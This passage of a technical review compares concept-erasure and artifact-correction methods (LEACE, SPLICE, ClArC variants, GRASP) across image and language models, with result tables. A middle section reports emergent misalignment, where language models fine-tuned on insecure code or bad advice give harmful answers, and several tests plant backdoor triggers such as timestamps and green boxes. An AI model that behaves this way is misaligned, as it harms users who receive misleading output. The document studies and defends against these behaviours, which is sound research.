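The gap can be much wider in a deep network. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method that is equivalent to mean projection for binary concepts. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. The orthogonal method's result overstates the likely harm from P-ClArC, which usually removes one direction at one layer. P-ClArC also has a constant term that the orthogonal method lacked.

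Oblique projections such as LEACE can make activations longer. In early experiments, activations at some layers grew until the model's output broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector.

### When the artifact goes with the diagnosis

A small average change can still destroy information the classifier needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that removing a concept also removes task features correlated with it. Belrose and colleagues credit them with showing, in theory and in experiments, that INLP damages useful parts of a representation even though they are orthogonal to the concept.

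The chest X-rays are a clear case because chest tubes treat pneumothorax and are a known shortcut for detecting it. He and colleagues used 19,237 images from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of those without. They took activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, removed the tube information with LEACE and trained new classifiers on the edited activations.

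They also tested a variant, TC-LEACE, which removes two tube directions, one found among images with a pneumothorax and one found among images without. This makes the average activations of images with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis, but not over the whole dataset. The table gives AUCs on new patients. The last two rows show how well a classifier can detect a tube among images with the same diagnosis.

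| What the classifier detects | Original activations | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax with a tube, linear classifier | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, non-linear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
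| Tube, better of a linear and a non-linear classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

In the second and third rows, the comparison images show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. After LEACE, the linear classifier could barely recognise a pneumothorax when a tube was also present. TC-LEACE avoided most of this loss and hid the tubes about as well as LEACE did.

He and colleagues prove that a linear classifier must face this kind of tradeoff. Suppose its score separates the two diagnoses and, among patients with the same diagnosis, has the same average with and without a tube. Patients with a tube have a pneumothorax more often, so their average score over the whole dataset must be higher. But linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires the averages with and without a tube to be equal. A guarded score must therefore either fail to separate the diagnoses or depend on the tube within at least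 one of them.

The same conflict explains why projecting the pattern-CAV, which is (1, 1) before scaling, out of all images ruined the diagnosis when every plaster was beside a benign lesion. The projection moves benign lesions with a plaster to (0, 0), benign lesions without one to (0.5, −0.5) and malignant lesions to (−0.5, 0.5). Images with and without a plaster now have the same average, as the theorem requires, but a linear classifier can still tell which benign lesions have a plaster.

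Estimating the direction from benign images alone gives (0, 1), and projection then moves all benign lesions to (1, 0) and all malignant ones to (−1, 0). A classifier can still guess which images had a plaster, because all of those lesions look benign. That would be harmless for ClArC, since the guess depends only on the lesion. Anders and colleagues estimate $v$ within one class, which gives a more suitable target but loses guardedness over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues made a similar adjustment to INLP by training each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class.

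Estimating the directions within classes requires enough images of each combination of class and concept. Each fit of TC-LEACE had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and in that group linear classifiers detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. The benefit of TC-LEACE also depends on how strongly the concept and the task are correlated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity portraits, it helped mainly with the most strongly correlated third, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

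### Preserving the task's covariance

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep guardedness over the whole dataset and try to limit the damage in another way. Their method, SPLICE, looks for a matrix $P$ that removes the covariance with the concept $t$ and preserves the covariance with the task label $y$:

$$P\,\text{cov}[a, t] = 0, \qquad P\,\text{cov}[a, y] = \text{cov}[a, y]$$

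Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE picks the one that changes the activations least. In the example with two correlated activations, suppose the covariance with the task is in the direction (1, 0.6). SPLICE maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1, 0.6x_1)$, with a mean squared change of 0.76, slightly more than LEACE's.

This makes no difference if one retrains a linear head without penalizing its weights. All three projections keep only $x_1$ or multiples of it, so the new head can compute the same scores from any of them. Holstege and colleagues prove that, in general, projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions after such retraining. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays, where SPLICE and LEACE gave nearly identical results for retrained linear classifiers. SPLICE cannot avoid the conflict with guardedness within each diagnosis either.

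The choice of projection matters when the head stays frozen, as it does in P-ClArC. Holstege and colleagues tested this case on language models that choose between "he" and "she" after a profession. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as associating plumbers with men, but keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLICE to 0.79, where 1 means no effect. The factor for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE.

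SPLICE thus kept the factual signal but also exaggerated it. In Llama 3 8B, the factor fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE, compared with 7.68 with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the task's covariance can distort the activations in other ways, and that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

They count R-ClArC among the methods that give up linear guardedness to keep more task information. This is fair, because R-ClArC leaves the activations of some images unchanged, so the overall covariance between activations and the artifact label generally does not reach zero. However, R-ClArC was not designed to achieve guardedness.

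Retraining the head can also bring back a bias that erasure had reduced. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier recognised their profession. With the original classifier, erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but the gap grew to 0.158. The retrained classifier was linear and the data were guarded, so guardedness alone does not ensure equal treatment within each profession.

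### What non-linear classifiers recover

Two groups can have the same average activation and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose half of all images contain a plaster and have an activation of −1 or 1 with equal probability, while the other half have an activation of 0. Both groups average 0, so the representation is linearly guarded, but squaring the activation identifies every plaster. Even a simple threshold at 0.5 classifies 75 per cent of the images correctly, which is possible because the guarantee concerns the loss, not the accuracy.

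Small neural networks find such patterns easily. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance on word embeddings, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. After mean projection, its accuracy was 81.6 per cent. In the celebrity portraits, non-linear classifiers had average AUCs of 0.863 to 0.903 for the attributes that LEACE had hidden from linear ones.

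*Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes projecting along the gradients of a neural network classifier, which can vary between examples, instead of along a fixed direction. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can prevent every non-linear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Their worst case is a concept that the representation stores in encrypted form.

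These results are a reason for caution about ClArC, but they do not refute it. The networks that recovered gender were trained to find it. The layers after a P-ClArC projection were trained beforehand to recognise moles or laptops, and they do not adapt to detect what is left of the artifact. They may still respond to some of it, because they learned from activations in which the artifact was useful. The network may therefore ignore the artifact even when the recovery rate is high, or use it even when the rate for linear classifiers is low. Finding out requires changing the artifact in the image and checking whether the output changes.

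### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Language model researchers have used projection to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept in the first place. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues responded the same year with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which projects chosen concept directions out of the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. Someone has to identify the unwanted directions first.

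Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, find the direction without labels. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and examines how each layer's weight matrix changed. The strongest component of that change has the form $pq^\top$, where $q$ is a direction in the layer's input and $p$ is a direction in its output. GRASP then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, this time removing that component from every gradient $g$:

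$$g \leftarrow g - (p^\top g\, q)\,pq^\top$$

Suppose the head of the skin network starts with weights (2, 0) and ordinary fine-tuning would change them to (2, 3). The change is (0, 3), so GRASP identifies the plaster weight and keeps it at 0 during the second run. If the weights were (2, 3) from the start, GRASP would leave them there, but RR-ClArC would shrink the plaster weight. GRASP prevents new reliance on a concept, whereas RR-ClArC reduces existing reliance. Both methods leave the concept in the representation.

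The method assumes that the unwanted concept changes the weights in one consistent way and that the task itself consists of many different skills. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the alignment between the component they find and the true one is then at least

$$1 - \frac{2\,\|\mu\|}{\alpha\sqrt{r}}$$

apart from an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. In this formula, $\alpha$ is the average strength of the unwanted part of the gradient, $\|\mu\|$ is the size of the average task part, and $r$ is roughly the number of separate skills. If the unwanted part is five times as strong as the task part and there are 16 skills, the alignment is at least 0.9. If a valid feature dominates the change instead, GRASP would block that. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting the component before removing it, much as a person has to judge the clusters in SpRAy.

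They tested GRASP on a model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write insecure code. The table shows how often the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned and how often it wrote vulnerable code, as it was fine-tuned to do. The CAFT figures are those they report for two ways of finding the directions, principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many separate features).

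| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also ran their gradient projection with a direction computed from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6 per cent after one pass through the data but 3.3 per cent after two. They attribute the increase to the model learning to represent the same behaviour in new directions. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC limit this risk by freezing the layers up to the chosen one, although the head can still learn to use any trace of the artifact outside $v$.

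The results were more mixed on a smaller model that they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, while projecting the same directions out of the activations during fine-tuning reduced them only to 1.3 per cent. But the model trained with activation projection followed the medical task more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against 2.28 for GRASP. In a third test, they used financial advice from Reddit in which right-leaning posts were over-represented, and GRASP cut the model's rightward drift on other political topics by more than half.

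## Tests in which researchers planted the artifact

Researchers who plant an artifact themselves can add it to every test image and see how the output of a corrected network changes. For example, they might put a timestamp on some training images of one class, train a network, and correct it. They can then test it on the same test photographs with and without a timestamp, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the timestamp.

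Researchers who plant an artifact also know exactly which images contain it and which pixels it occupies. Planting works for other kinds of data too. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes static noise planted in the electrocardiograms of patients with a thickened heart muscle, in the first second of one of the 12 signals. But a planted artifact usually looks much the same in every image, whereas real plasters differ in colour, shape and position.

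### How to measure the remaining reliance

The most direct measure is the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images with the artifact. A network that ignores the artifact should have almost no gap. A small gap can remain for other reasons, because the artifact may hide part of the object or make the image harder to read. Accuracy also misses any effect too weak to change the predicted class. Anders and colleagues therefore define a network's sensitivity as the average change in its output when the artifact is added:

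$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-}\|f(h(x)) - f(x)\|$$

Here $X^-$ is the set of images without the artifact, and $h$ adds the artifact to an image.

Artifact relevance uses relevance maps instead. It is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the artifact:

$$R_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\sum_i |R_i M_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Here, $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 if the pixel belongs to the artifact and 0 otherwise. If a plaster covers two pixels with relevances of 3 and −1, and the only other relevant pixel has a relevance of 6, the plaster's share is 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. Like the maps, this measure suits only artifacts with a definite location.

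Two further measures look at the activations. TCAV, the share of images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score, should be near 0.5 after a successful correction. Since TCAV ignores the size of the effect, Dreyer and colleagues also report the average magnitude:

$$\text{TCAV}_{\text{sens}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot v\right|$$

RR-ClArC minimises the square of the same dot product, so a low value mainly confirms that the training met its objective. Pahde and colleagues use a less circular measure, which replaces the CAV with the change in activations that the artifact causes in each image. An error in the CAV therefore cannot hide any remaining sensitivity to the artifact.

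### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues used the coloured MNIST digits again for their simplest test of A-ClArC. In both the training set and the ordinary test set, 20 per cent of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. All the uncorrected networks scored about 99 per cent on the ordinary test set. When every test image had the colour, some networks lost little accuracy and others fell to about 10 per cent, the score for giving the same answer every time.

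The researchers then trained each network for ten more epochs, colouring 20 per cent of the images of every digit. Afterwards, all the networks did nearly as well on fully coloured images as on the ordinary test set. The researchers could not have found the problem using the ordinary test set alone, since the uncorrected networks scored only about 0.02 percentage points higher on it than on images without colour.

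This is a clear success, but the conditions were easy because the researchers knew the exact colour and painted it directly onto the digits, so they did not need a CAV. The experiment confirms that a network stops using a colour once the colour no longer predicts the digit, but does not test whether adding an estimated direction to the activations works as well.

P-ClArC had to rely on a CAV. When half or all of the test images were coloured, the corrected networks outperformed the uncorrected ones, but their accuracy still fell somewhat as the share of coloured images rose. The results varied widely between colours.

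As a control, Anders and colleagues replaced the CAV with a random vector. The networks then performed much worse than they had uncorrected, so the improvement from the CAV depended on its direction. The size of the drop is surprising because one random direction among many normally carries little of an image's information.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports a related correction of a network that classified chess pieces and relied on planted watermarks. Moving the activations along a learned direction raised accuracy on watermarked images from 34 to 65 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 93 to 92 per cent, so a gap of 27 points remained between the two. Random directions were almost harmless, and accuracy on watermarked images stayed the same in nine of ten trials.

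### Watermarks and patterns in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues also planted artifacts they had found in ImageNet. They cut a watermark or pattern out of real photographs and pasted it onto every validation image. They fine-tuned VGG16 on 100 classes for ten epochs with A-ClArC, which pasted the same artifact onto some training images. They fine-tuned a second copy in the same way but without the pasted artifacts, so the comparison separates the effect of A-ClArC from that of extra training.

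| Artifact | Effect of A-ClArC on accuracy with the artifact |
|---|---|
| Chinese characters, "carton" | Clear improvement |
| Jigsaw pattern, "jigsaw puzzle" | Large improvement, to about 50% |
| Mannequin head, "stole" | Slight improvement |
| Watermark, "garbage truck" | Very slight improvement at best |
| Latin-letter watermark, "carton" | No visible improvement |
| Rounded corners, "stole" | No visible improvement |

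Accuracy on unaltered images did not visibly suffer in any of the six cases.

The garbage truck result surprised the researchers. SpRAy had found a well-separated cluster of images with this watermark, but pasting it onto other images barely lowered accuracy even without A-ClArC, so A-ClArC had little accuracy to restore. The watermark may raise the "garbage truck" score without often making it the highest. A well-separated cluster can therefore point to an artifact that rarely changes the network's answer by itself.

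The jigsaw pattern is harder to interpret. It made the comparison network's accuracy collapse, but in many images it is the only thing that identifies the class, so it is arguably a valid feature of a jigsaw puzzle. It also covers much of the photograph, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to a shortcut.

A-ClArC's advantage was more consistent in the relevance maps than in the accuracies. In the examples shown, fine-tuning with A-ClArC steadily reduced the relevance of the artifact, including the garbage truck watermark. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the maps less systematically and increased the relevance of the Chinese characters.

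### Adding and removing the same vector

A mannequin head or a man's upper body is difficult to paste convincingly onto other photographs. For such artifacts, Anders and colleagues planted the CAV instead, adding it to the activations of every test image at the layer where they applied the correction. This makes the test partly circular. If one adds $c$ times the direction $v$ to the activations, P-ClArC gives

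$$h(a + cv) = (I - vv^\top)(a + cv) + vv^\top z = h(a)$$

because $v$ has length 1 and the projection removes all of $cv$. The equation holds for any direction, including a random one. A perfect result would therefore be guaranteed even if $v$ had nothing to do with mannequins.

The recovery was not quite perfect, probably because the researchers mixed the activations and the CAV in equal parts, which also weakens everything else in the activations. For the mannequin heads at layer 4, adding the CAV lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, relative to the largest score for each image. P-ClArC brought the two scores back to 0.87 and 0.11.

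The same objection applies to A-ClArC in hidden layers, because fine-tuning and the test both move activations along the same CAV, although there the result is not guaranteed. The fine-tuned networks did much better than the comparison networks in all four examples, and at the best layer they did almost as well as on unaltered activations, which shows that they learned to ignore the CAV.

Anders and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add two checks. They test whether adding the CAV favours the artifact's class over the correct one, as it did for the mannequin heads. A positive result shows that the CAV represents something typical of the class, which could still be a valid feature. They also trace the CAV back to the pixels with LRP to see whether it responds to the artifact.

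This second check is fairly precise for coloured digits. Ordinary digits are white, so turning one blue means removing red and green, and most of the relevance for the blue-digit CAV was in those two channels. For photographs, the maps can show that a CAV responds to the wrong object, but a poorly aligned CAV can still pass the check.

The researchers also compare relevance maps of real photographs before and after the correction. The artifact was already in these photographs, so the comparison is not circular. It shows whether relevance has shifted away from the artifact in a few examples, but not how often a prediction would change if the artifact appeared elsewhere.

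In the skin lesion tests at the input layer, P-ClArC undid most of the effect of a CAV that did not represent plasters, which shows why the checks matter. The tests on unaltered images are more informative. In the two ImageNet classes measured, applying P-ClArC changed the average relative scores by no more than 0.03, so the projection did little harm there.

### RR-ClArC against three other corrections

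Dreyer and colleagues avoided the circular test by adding artifacts to the images themselves. They compared RR-ClArC with A-ClArC, P-ClArC and Right for the Right Reasons in three networks and on four datasets:

- In ISIC 2019, they hid a text message in the last two or three bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images. This changes a value by at most 7 on a scale from 0 to 255.
- In the Bone Age dataset, which consists of X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20 per cent of the images in one of five age groups. The change turns black into dark grey and leaves white as it is, so it also reduces contrast.
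- In ImageNet, they put a timestamp on half of the pictures of tench.
- In CelebA, they used an existing correlation. People with collars rarely have blond hair in these portraits, and the networks had learned to use collars when predicting hair colour.

The timestamp was partly a shortcut and partly a backdoor. Dreyer and colleagues also stamped 0.1 per cent of the images from all classes and relabelled them "tench" to make the networks respond more strongly to the timestamp. That comes to about 1,100 training images, roughly twice the number of stamped pictures that really showed tench.

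The researchers fine-tuned all networks for ten epochs, including the uncorrected ones and those later corrected with P-ClArC. The ClArC methods used pattern-CAVs. Right for the Right Reasons used masks of the timestamps and collars, and whole-image masks for brightness and hidden text. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, followed by that on images with the artifact.

| Network and correction | ISIC, hidden text | Bone Age, brightness | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
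|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG16** | | | | |
| None | 76.2 / 34.9 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 / 49.0 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
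| **ResNet-18** | | | | |
| None | 81.8 / 56.8 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 96.8 / 58.3 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 78.7 / 61.1 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 95.5 / 74.7 |
| P-ClArC | 60.8 / 59.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 |
| A-ClArC | 77.1 / 65.0 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.5 / 71.2 | 71.1 / 74.2 | 66.5 / 64.0 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| **EfficientNet-B0** | | | | |
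| None | 84.2 / 62.9 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 83.1 / 68.7 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 19.7 / 29.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.7 / 75.6 | 77.6 / 70.3 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC has the highest accuracy on images with the artifact in 11 of the 12 comparisons and ties with P-ClArC in the other. Some of its leads are small. On CelebA with ResNet-18, for instance, it beats Right for the Right Reasons by 0.6 points, with standard errors of 2.8 points.

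With VGG16 on ISIC, the hidden text lowered accuracy by 41.3 percentage points, and RR-ClArC restored 22.1 of them, or 54 per cent. Averaged over the nine comparisons with planted artifacts, RR-ClArC restored about 76 per cent of the lost accuracy, A-ClArC about 53 per cent, and P-ClArC and Right for the Right Reasons only about 20 per cent each.

P-ClArC's results varied widely around their average. With VGG16 on Bone Age, it recovered 95 per cent of the loss, nearly matching RR-ClArC without changing any weights for the correction. But with EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC, it reduced clean accuracy from 84.2 to 19.7 per cent. Right for the Right Reasons worked better on timestamps and collars than on brightness, which no mask can isolate.

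After RR-ClArC, accuracy was 1.1 to 17.3 points lower on images with a planted artifact than on clean images in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, ResNet-18 on Bone Age, accuracy was higher on the brightened X-rays than on the clean ones. The correction had lowered accuracy on the clean X-rays by 4 points, so a small gap between the two does not always mean that the network is as accurate as before.

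Of the planted artifacts, the hidden text in VGG16 had the largest remaining gap. The text hides almost none of the image, so poor visibility cannot explain the gap. The network's sensitivity to the CAV had fallen by 97 per cent, so its remaining reliance on the text must have involved something this measure does not capture, such as other directions or larger movements along the same direction.

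For collars, the gap was still 20.5 points in ResNet-18 and 14.4 in EfficientNet-B0. These figures are harder to interpret because the images with and without collars show different people. In EfficientNet-B0, sensitivity to the CAV rounded to zero, but the share of relevance on the collar fell only from 26.1 to 21.3 per cent.

### When the measures disagree

The timestamp results for EfficientNet-B0 show how much the conclusion can depend on the measure. Sensitivity in the last column is scaled so that the uncorrected network's value is 100.

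| Correction | Accuracy with timestamp | Relevance on timestamp | TCAV | Sensitivity to the CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 18.6% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 59.1% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 32 |
| P-ClArC | 54.6% | 20.5% | 0.21 | 43 |
| A-ClArC | 69.9% | 18.9% | 0.90 | 46 |
| RR-ClArC | 70.8% | 13.2% | 0.56 | 31 |

A-ClArC recovered almost all the lost accuracy without reducing the timestamp's share of the relevance. Right for the Right Reasons cut that share as much as RR-ClArC did but restored far less accuracy. A relevance map adds up the contributions to one output score, whereas accuracy depends on which class scores highest, so relevance and accuracy need not change together.

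The P-ClArC figures in the last two columns presumably describe the head without the projection. With the projection, a small step along $v$ would have no effect, so the sensitivity would always be zero. Accuracy on images that contain the artifact is the safer measure for comparing methods.

### Class-specific correction and ablations

To find the ImageNet classes that need features resembling a timestamp, Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamp to images from all classes and picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG16, these included web sites, scoreboards, digital clocks and cash machines. They then measured how each correction changed accuracy on clean images of these classes.

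In VGG16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC caused a significant drop. RR-ClArC caused a similar drop when it penalised all classes, but restricting the penalty to the "tench" score prevented it.

Other tests varied the parts of RR-ClArC in VGG16. Pattern-CAVs gave the highest accuracy on images with each of the three planted artifacts. Strong penalties took effect within one epoch, but very strong ones lowered accuracy further with each additional epoch. On ISIC and Bone Age, relevance maps also stopped making sense once the penalty was too strong.

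Penalising the class scores was more reliable than penalising the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, which is what the original Right for the Right Reasons does. Penalising the logarithms worked well on Bone Age but failed to remove the timestamp shortcut in ImageNet. Choosing random signs for the classes worked slightly better than using 1 for all of them. It made no clear difference whether the penalty used the square of the dot product, its absolute value or the cosine.

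### What the conditions in R-ClArC recover

*Reactive Model Correction* examines how much P-ClArC harms a model's predictions on clean images and whether applying it only when a condition is met can prevent this. Two of its tests use FunnyBirds, a program that renders artificial birds from interchangeable parts.

For the backdoor test, the researchers added a green box to 33 per cent of the training images of one class and relabelled them as the other class. For the shortcut test, they used ten classes and planted up to ten kinds of background object in half of the images of class 0. Four of the classes, including class 0, differed from one another only in their beaks, which made the network more likely to rely on the objects instead.

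The third test used ISIC 2019 and corrected three natural artifacts at once: plasters, skin markers and bright reflections. The researchers also cut reflections out of real images and pasted them onto every test image. In all three tests, they computed the CAVs from images with and without the added artifact, which should give better directions than an ordinary dataset would.

The first number in each cell is again accuracy on clean images, and the second is accuracy on images with the artifact. For ISIC, the second number is accuracy on images with the superimposed reflections.

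| Test and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor** | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100 | 40.1 / 100 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
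| **Shortcut** | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 93.3 / 100 | 3.6 / 100 | 93.3 / 100 | 92.6 / 100 | 93.3 / 100 |
| VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |
| **ISIC 2019** | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
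| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy in every row. On ISIC, accuracy fell by 16 to 34 points, and using both conditions brought it back to within a point of the original. The paper attributes the drop to artifact directions that overlap with valid features. For example, images of pale skin or white skin patches had high activations along the reflection direction. In the EfficientNet-B0 used for the shortcut test, the cosine between one object's CAV and the average direction of a bird class reached 0.90.

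In the shortcut test, VGG16's clean accuracy also fell as P-ClArC removed more of the ten artifact objects, but R-ClArC kept it much higher.

High clean accuracy alone does not show that a correction works, because an uncorrected network has it too. The best result was for ResNet-18 in the backdoor test, where using both conditions raised accuracy on images with the green box from 12.1 to 97.0 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, using both conditions changed neither accuracy, so R-ClArC repaired none of the errors that the box caused, although the box's share of the relevance in VGG16 fell from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent.

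The shortcut test provides even less evidence about whether R-ClArC removes a shortcut. The planted objects appear with birds of class 0, as in the training data, so they indicate the correct class. For ResNet-18 and VGG16, the P-ClArC figures are what one would expect if the network assigned nearly every image to class 0. The class condition applies the projection only to images already assigned to class 0. With this condition, the correction would then change no predictions, which would explain why its accuracies match those of the uncorrected networks. In EfficientNet-B0, the correction did change predictions, and the network then misclassified almost every bird that appeared with the planted objects.

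On ISIC, the conditions that best protected clean images tended to correct less. With VGG16, P-ClArC raised accuracy on images with added reflections from 20.1 to 56.8 per cent. The class condition raised it to 47.7 per cent, and both conditions together raised it to only 27.4 per cent. *Reactive Model Correction* attributes such differences to conditions that fail to trigger when they should. The reflection detector was trained on natural reflections and may have missed many of the added ones.

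## Tests on artifacts already present in medical images and photographs

A real plaster is harder to study than one added to the image artificially because nobody has a second photograph of the same mole without it. Researchers can compare images with and without plasters, but these show different moles. Anders and colleagues point out that such a comparison may be inconclusive when there are few images, and that it cannot show how the artifact affected any single image.

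Test accuracy is ambiguous too, because removing a shortcut can lower it. Suppose a network correctly classifies 99 of 100 moles with plasters, but only 90 after a correction. The correction may have removed a shortcut that produced nine of the right answers, or it may have damaged features the network needs. Anders and colleagues note that this makes a successful correction hard to distinguish from one that simply disrupts the network.

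Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They add the CAV to the activations, which is partly circular, or look at relevance maps for a few images. They can also cut an artifact out of one photograph and paste it into others, but a pasted plaster may cover part of the lesion and cause errors unrelated to a shortcut.

### Plasters beside skin lesions

Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC to the plasters in ISIC 2019, which appear only beside ordinary moles, the largest class. They fine-tuned a VGG16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, for 100 epochs. The network correctly classified 82.15 per cent of the held-out images.

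They then added the plaster CAV to the activations at layer 10. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average probability of "ordinary mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection brought both almost back to their original values. It worked about equally well at layer 4, where the probabilities returned to 0.96 and 0.52.

These figures come from the training images, because ISIC 2019 has no labelled test set, so the starting value of 0.97 is much higher than it would probably be on new images. The averages are also not quite consistent. Before the change, the network was nearly always right and gave "ordinary mole" an average of 0.51, so about half of the images must have shown ordinary moles. If that average then rose to 0.94, the network must still have recognised most of them, and the average for the correct class could not have fallen below about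 0.4. The reported average of 0.11 presumably gives more weight to the other types of lesion.

The relevance maps are for unaltered photographs of moles with plasters. At layer 4, the CAV responded partly to the mole itself, and the projection sometimes reduced the mole's relevance along with the plaster's. At layer 10, the CAV responded almost only to the plaster. After the projection, the plaster lost much of its relevance and the mole gained some.

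This is encouraging, but the experiment uses only three photographs, all of ordinary moles. It does not measure how often the corrected network would miss a melanoma with a plaster beside it, which is the dangerous case.

### Shirt collars in photographs of faces

For a second test, Anders and colleagues used Adience, a collection of everyday face photographs labelled "male" or "female". Shirt collars are common in the photographs of men and rare in those of women. A VGG16 network trained on four fifths of the data was 94.02 per cent accurate on the rest, and it used collars as a sign of "male". The researchers computed the collar CAV from hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars.

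At layer 10, adding this CAV raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection then overshot the original values, leaving "female" at 0.60, compared with 0.49 originally, and "male" at 0.40. Anders and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may have relied so heavily on collars that removing them shifted its predictions toward "female", or the CAV may have included other features that go with collars in photographs of men. The relevance maps support the second explanation because they show that the CAV also responded to uncovered ears.

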